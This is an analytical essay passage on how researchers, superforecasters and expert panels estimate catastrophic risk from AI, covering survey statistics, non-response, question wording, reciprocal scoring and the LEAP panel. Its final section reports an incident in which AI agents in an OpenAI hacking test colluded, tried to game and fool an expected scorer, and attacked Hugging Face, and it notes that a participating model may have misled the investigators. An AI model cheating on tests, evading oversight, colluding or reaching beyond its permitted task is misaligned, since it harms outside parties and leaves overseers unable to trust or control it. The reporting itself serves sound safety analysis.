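The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are, but the mean does. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the survey. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. The researchers at the low end can't offset such a high answer, because nobody can answer less than 0%.

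Press reports have used both averages, not always correctly. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is the median, and it also covers disempowerment, which the headlines left out. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high. Another common claim, that about half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, is based on a share of respondents rather than an average. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question. IFLScience reported these figures as the shares who gave *more* than 10%, but in the published paper they are the shares who gave at least 10%. The difference matters because so many people answer exactly 10%.

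The median is the right figure for describing a typical researcher. The mean is appropriate for combining all the opinions into one probability, with each respondent weighted equally, but it mostly reflects the worried minority. Neither average shows that researchers share a view, since their answers cover most of the scale.

Researchers are also less gloomy than either average suggests. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Many apparently think AI could turn out very well or very badly. Nearly half of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

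### The survey of December 2024

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the sample and the main results.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
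| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10% | 41% to 51%, by version | 51%, all versions together |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |

The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two fit Portfolio's report that the median was 10% and that 26% of respondents gave 25% or more. Hanania is the only source for the lowest quartile. The two surveys are fairly comparable because both drew on the same six venues and the general question still asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The main differences are the lower response rate and the 472 replies that the organisers removed because they had invited the respondents by mistake.

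The median doubled in fourteen months, but researchers' opinions probably didn't change much. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and very few would pick 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until more than half of them answer 10% or higher, and then it jumps. In 2023 more than 41% already gave such an answer, so at most about one researcher in ten had to change their answer for the median to double. The mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. If about half of the respondents got the general version again, and their answers were as spread out as in 2023, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty. The change in who replied could also explain the rise.

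The 2024 figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the worried minority contributes to the mean. Suppose respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 15%. To reach Portfolio's overall mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined, the remaining quarter would have to average about 50%, contributing 13 of the 18 percentage points.

### Who does not answer

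Most of the people invited to take the survey in Grace (2024) never replied, and they may think differently from those who did. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, and that those researchers may not have opened the survey.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended an event about the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer to an adapted version of the general question was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. Much of the gap presumably reflects who chooses to attend such an event, although the audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and the organisers had added a condition to the question.

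AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the sample was skewed towards people worried about AI risk. The invitation was vague, so few people could have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and almost every professional safety researcher would presumably say that. The best evidence is that researchers who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", and so had little reason to seek out a survey on AI risk, gave the same median as the full sample, 5%.

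The organisers also compared some traits of respondents and non-respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation lowered the overall figures. These comparisons can't detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same recorded traits. In 2024 the organisers invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't replied, and twelve did. Two said they were partly motivated by wanting to prevent possible consequences of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

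If 45% of the 2023 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone invited would be 29%. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered 0%, about 6% of those invited would still have put the risk at 10% or more. So non-response could have inflated the averages considerably, but it can't have produced the finding that well over a thousand published AI researchers consider the risk substantial.

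### How far the answers depend on the question

The dates the same researchers predict depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The form of the question also matters. The answers implied an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 34 years when Grace and colleagues asked for its probability by certain years, but in 17 years when they asked for the year in which the probability would reach certain levels.

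The risk estimates look steadier, with a median of 5% for the general version, the hundred-year version and the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 10% for the version about loss of control. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But the loss-of-control version should not have had a higher median than the general version, since neither has a deadline. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe (a war fought with obedient AI weapons is another), so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The answers were probably higher because the question describes a particular way for things to go wrong, and people find a catastrophe more believable when they can picture how it happens. The bunching of answers at 5% and 10% then exaggerates the difference, as it did between 2023 and 2024.

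All of these versions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether asking for a percentage is a problem. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny may feel that 1% is the smallest sensible answer. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question.

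AI Impacts answers that a person who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that only one study has found the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. The whole-number argument is a good response to the idea that respondents merely rounded up. It's less convincing if many of them had no figure in mind before they saw the question, because its form could then influence their answer. Many of the researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI may have done so because it already worried them.

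Many respondents probably made up their figure on the spot. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and each person gives three estimates for each of four tasks that AI might learn to do, then answers questions about human-level AI, the pace of progress and several social risks. That leaves perhaps a minute for the question about extinction. Carlsmith wrote a long report on the same subject, and his central estimate still moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so an estimate made in a minute can hardly be more stable.

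Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. AI Impacts admits it doesn't know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments suggest they had other disasters in mind. The question also doesn't specify whether to assume governments will act. One of Hanania's readers points out that some of the optimists are surely counting on a ban or strict regulation, in which case it would be a mistake to cite their low figures as a reason not to regulate.

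Respondents' answers to the extinction question don't seem to fit well with their other concerns. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% said so of very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. That survey's response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts. Some respondents may not have meant a 10% chance of catastrophe very literally, since on most people's values a 10% chance of losing the human future would be far worse than widespread deepfakes. Still, a person can consistently worry more about deepfakes, which are certain, than about a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date.

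### Risk estimates and the wish to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Judging by the figures, this was a survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's Romanian report on that survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of the 103 researchers wanted development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, for a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so "more than half" may not hold for the field as a whole.

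Cybernews did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so this result is not an estimate of catastrophic risk. Its closest question was whether a self-improving AI system could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, but a person could agree and still put the chance of an actual catastrophe at 1%. Almost half of the respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. When asked about the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named misuse by people, the most common answer, and only 20.4% named AI systems with the wrong goals. So at least a third of the respondents wanted a slowdown or a halt but considered something other than misaligned AI the greatest danger.

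In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, but only 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years. The same share chose a faster pace. So at least about one researcher in six saw a risk of 10% or more and did not choose a slower pace. Some may expect great benefits from AI, and some may doubt that slower progress would make it safer.

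Support for slowing down was 34% in the earlier survey and 55% in the Cybernews survey, but the two figures are hard to compare because Cybernews had a much smaller sample, recruited it differently and offered a temporary halt as an answer. Researchers may well have changed their minds, since the Cybernews survey came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company during a test and the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey with yet another wording, in which 29% of researchers favoured pushing ahead and four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, a view that someone content with the present pace could share.

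### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI. The probability of catastrophe depends on many such influences, including how companies compete, how governments react to accidents and whether the public accepts the technology.

AI researchers have also had trouble forecasting their own field. In 2016 they estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 they estimated 2060. Little more than a year later, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, their estimate was 2047. It was reasonable to revise the date after that year's progress, but the size of the revision suggests that most researchers had not expected that progress.

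Skill at building AI systems does not imply knowledge of the arguments about controlling them, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the survey, researchers who had barely thought about advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result was not produced by worried researchers choosing to take part, but it also suggests that the 5% figure depends little on study of the question, and perhaps little on expertise.

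Surveys can instead define experts by their knowledge of AI's harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on identifying, assessing or addressing these harms. They needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. Such people have thought about the question at length. But this kind of sample also selects more strongly for concern, because people who expect AI to do no harm rarely make a career of studying its harms, and this panel also accepted participants who nominated themselves.

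One could also ask the staff of the leading AI companies, who see new systems months before anyone else. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of them, because these companies now publish less at the venues it samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has elsewhere declined to give a figure, said at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees, many of them from safety teams, through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Company staff also have a financial interest in the subject, and Mary Phuong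 of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her for that reason.

AI Impacts defends its survey on more modest grounds than the headlines suggest, as evidence of what researchers think. It does not consider the forecasts very reliable, and it notes that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far off. But the survey does show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Respondents don't have to be good forecasters to disprove that claim, because it was about their opinions.

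Its other argument is that no one can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up or restrict a technology is betting on some view of the future. Without a tested model, the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. No other large group knows the technology better than AI researchers, and a politician who ignores them because they forecast poorly is unlikely to forecast better. This is a good reason to listen to them, but a much weaker reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 1% or 20%, because people can know more than others about how AI works and still not know enough to estimate this risk. Another option is to choose people with a record of accurate forecasts and teach them about AI.

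## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on threats to humanity in general. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters, led the research team. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement and arrive at estimates that both groups could accept.

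### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages and 59 questions. Participants first made their forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The fourth stage closed on 31 October 2022, after which nobody could revise a forecast.

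Most of the prize money was for writing arguments that persuaded others, forecasting events that would happen soon enough to check, and guessing what other participants would say, not for predicting extinction.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. Dropouts probably made the sample even less typical, since about half of the experts left before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

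### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, and payment for a correct forecast about 2100 would come too late for most of them. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which the organiser divides good forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

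This could easily reward laziness. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too.

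The argument depends on everyone who does the work reaching the same answer. That is plausible for pandemics, which have centuries of records, but much less so for AI, where two groups can study the question for months and still disagree by a factor of eight. When people disagree like this, the best way to win is to know what the others believe, whether or not they are right.

Reciprocal scoring has done well in one test. Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or a third group that had no reason to expect any scoring. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. But the comparison required questions with known answers, so it can't show how well the method works for events many decades away.

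The tournament also changed the method slightly. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. This removed the temptation to shade their own forecast towards the answer they expected from others. But the score depended on the predictions about other people, so participants had no direct financial reason to get their own long-run forecast right.

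People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. If skill at predicting colleagues goes with skill at predicting the world, the low estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. A simpler reason to expect the pattern is that people often assume others think as they do, which earns a high score for anyone whose own view is close to the median, even without special knowledge of AI.

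### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
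| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' figures come from only 29 or 30 people, so recruiting a few different people could have changed them noticeably. The median estimates for extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalls these as the figures for extinction from AI.

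The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 at 4%. They thought AI was about half as likely to cause one, but about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and one who puts it at 3% may therefore agree on what to fund next.

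After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something comparably transformative. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from the 0.225% the same people gave in the tournament. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

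However, the wording had also changed, from extinction caused by AI in the tournament question to human extinction from any cause in the later one. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, and the median for all the experts was 6%. Someone who thought AGI made no difference could have given the same answers, so the increase is weak evidence about how much risk either group attributes to AGI.

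### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during the debate. This is surprising if each side took the other to be honest and well informed, because each should then have treated the other's estimates as evidence. Dozens of careful superforecasters put the probability of extinction below 1%, while most AI experts put it much higher. The full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), treats the failure to converge as its most puzzling scientific result.

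Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk an embarrassing score. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate reflects poorly on the worried participants, but the difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is easy to explain without bias. A person who expects danger only from superhuman AI would sincerely forecast low risk for the next few years and high risk later.

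The debate may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster on one of the teams who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, which left little time for the few disagreements that mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier hype that had ended in disappointment, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who doubted that a machine could understand causality. After McCluskey referred them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person thought the problem might be solvable.

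More time might not have helped. According to Karger, 22 people who later spent 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk barely converged either. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their old estimates. But on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over about the same period. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk. Forecasters with good records do not all give low figures, so the superforecaster median partly reflects which forecasters took part.

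### What the resolved questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025 (many of the 59 topics had questions for several dates). Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the questions were about standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

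| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised every time, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The difference between the most and the least accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. The experts were, however, less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists in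 both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only about AI, so the study doesn't support a general rule of trusting specialists on their own subject.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two very simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts did better than individuals, but did not clearly beat the trend formula.

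### From capability to catastrophe

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, correcting that error alone would probably raise their estimate of catastrophic risk only slightly. The probability of catastrophe is the probability that somebody builds advanced AI multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe, and an error about capability mainly affects the first. Most superforecasters already expected AGI by 2100, and Astral Codex Ten interprets their forecasts as a probability of roughly 80%. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimate of catastrophe from 2.13% to about 2.7%. To reach the AI experts' 12%, they would also have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is not direct evidence about that.

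The other factor, the risk once AGI exists, may still depend on when it arrives. If that is 2030 rather than 2080, people have less time to learn how to control it, and the period of danger before 2100 is fifty years longer. A forecaster who had counted on decades of preparation should raise her estimate of catastrophe if progress is faster than she expected. So should the superforecasters on McCluskey's team who thought AI was mostly hype, because they have lost one of their reasons for a low estimate.

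Other arguments for a low estimate have held up better. Hadshar summarises the teams' written arguments. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by hunting them, that humans would defend themselves, and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. More worried forecasters replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. Better test scores make an AI with such abilities somewhat easier to imagine, but they don't show that it would try to use them or that people would fail to stop it.

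One could instead use the four results to judge which group to trust. The experts' forecasts made each result two to four times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts did. The results are not independent, because a single surprise, that AI systems improved faster than expected, explains all four. A combined likelihood ratio of about 4 is therefore more reasonable than the ratio of about 65 obtained by multiplying the four together. A reader who initially trusted the two groups equally would then give the experts a weight of 80%, and the weighted average of the groups' forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 7% to 10%. This calculation assumes that people who are better at predicting AI progress are also better at predicting its consequences.

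The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. But the accuracy scores combine AI with renewable energy, bioweapons and other subjects, so they are a poor test of whether the people who understood AI best were more worried about it. The study gives no good reason to prefer either estimate, 12% or 2.13%.

### Forecasting records and events that cannot recur

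Superforecasters earned their reputation on large numbers of questions that were resolved within months or a few years. Their forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasters had predicted. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

Observers would also learn very little from survival. Suppose that humanity reaches 2100. The superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.38% and the AI experts gave it 3%, so survival had a probability of 99.62% on the first forecast and 97% on the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A person who had trusted both groups equally would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent civilisations that all faced the same risk and survived. Astral Codex Ten points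 out that the participants understood this and had little to gain, in reward or reputation, from adjusting such small numbers.

An AI catastrophe that left survivors would be more informative. It would favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 12 to 2.13, or nearly 6 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

Good calibration at ordinary probabilities may not extend to very small ones. Showing that a forecaster can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% would take many thousands of questions, compared with a few hundred for 30% and 40%. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low. Forecasters could also score well on the short-run questions by expecting nothing unusual, which is partly why the no-change formula did so well, and that formula would continue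 to do well until the year of a catastrophe.

The tournament's designers did not claim to have solved this, but they argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts could save many lives, even if the improvement were modest and limited to the next one to five years. The next check will come from questions that resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would confirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1 on when AGI arrives, but it won't show whether AGI leads to disaster.

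### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys superforecasters, members of the public, and AI experts with technical and non-technical backgrounds. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can track opinion as AI changes.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the expert medians for an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The experts answered for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

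| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid world. For that world, experts attribute about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow world. In their written explanations, worried and unworried forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

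Speeding up AI would not necessarily multiply the risk by five. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why with an example from the COVID pandemic. A forecaster may predict more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, even though she believes masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely if rival governments are racing each other, and the race would itself be dangerous. To isolate the effect of speed, the institute would have to ask about two worlds that differ only in how fast AI progresses.

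The experts' 10% estimate assuming rapid AI progress is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption, even though AI advanced a great deal in between. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. In 2022, 44% of all the tournament's experts had spent more than 200 hours of the previous year working directly on existential risks. The gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" in that tournament may therefore reflect how the organisers chose the experts as much as what experts know.

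Wave 9 also covered much smaller disasters. All three groups estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the institute reports each group's median for this question.

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| Experts | 62% |
| Public | 35% |

Here the superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than the experts. Their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk may therefore reflect a belief that extinction is much less likely than a deadly accident, rather than a general belief that AI is harmless. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035, so it should be possible to check this forecast fairly soon.

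### A vote share reported as a probability

To combine the two rows of expert estimates into one overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely each kind of progress is. An earlier LEAP wave seemed to provide these probabilities. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which left about half for a moderate scenario.

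The survey had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Critics, including titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Two panelists could both answer 23% and have very different beliefs. One might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that everybody on the panel chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The other might be certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing it. Only the first thinks there is a real chance of unmistakably rapid progress. A third panelist, who thought unmistakably rapid progress was 51% likely, might answer 51%, the average share she expects, or 100%, the single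 most likely result.

A co-author defended the report's original wording, arguing that the panel's later judgement can stand in for the truth when a question has no objective answer, which is also the idea behind reciprocal scoring. This defence has some force, because if each respondent gave the average share of panelists she expected to choose the rapid scenario, her answer would equal the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose it. But most readers would not interpret "a 23% chance of rapid progress" that way. Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem because its participants predict other people's probabilities, so their answers are already probabilities of the event itself.

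Critics also complained that the slowest scenario was not very slow and that panelists could not predict slower progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slowest scenario also covered anything slower, and he agreed that the institute should make this clear when presenting the results. He added that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

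By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its online summary. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. That figure cannot be used to weight Wave 9's 10%. The rapid scenario would add half a percentage point to the risk by 2100 if the experts think unmistakably rapid progress is 5% likely, but four points if they think it is 40% likely.

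## Evidence from AI systems and incidents

LEAP's panelists had to imagine how AI will behave in 2050, but researchers can already test part of the case for catastrophe on existing systems. The case requires four claims to be true: AI can become capable enough to overpower people, AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, they do so even when people try to correct them, and this behaviour can grow into a permanent loss of human control. (A system's aim is whatever its behaviour works towards, whether or not the system wants anything.) Carlsmith's six premises largely overlap with these claims. One incident in July 2026 bears on all four.

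### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, could break into computer programs. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

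Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours they could work out the hidden data for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Some risked failing their own task to gather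 information for the others.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent only six days at OpenAI and could not read all of it, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to make the incident look worse than it was, so the broad account is probably sound.

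### Whether AI can become capable enough

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026. In the accompanying release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), he describes "significant leaps in model capabilities" since the first edition a year earlier. The agents in the July attack demonstrated such capabilities in practice by getting into a real company's servers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things by working together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

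Developers also measure capability directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, combines many tests into one index. A model from June 2024 scores 130, Mythos 5 scores 159, and its successor Mythos 5.1 scores 162. This is a large gain over two years, but the margins of error for the two Mythos models overlap, so the index doesn't establish that Mythos 5.1 is better than Mythos 5.

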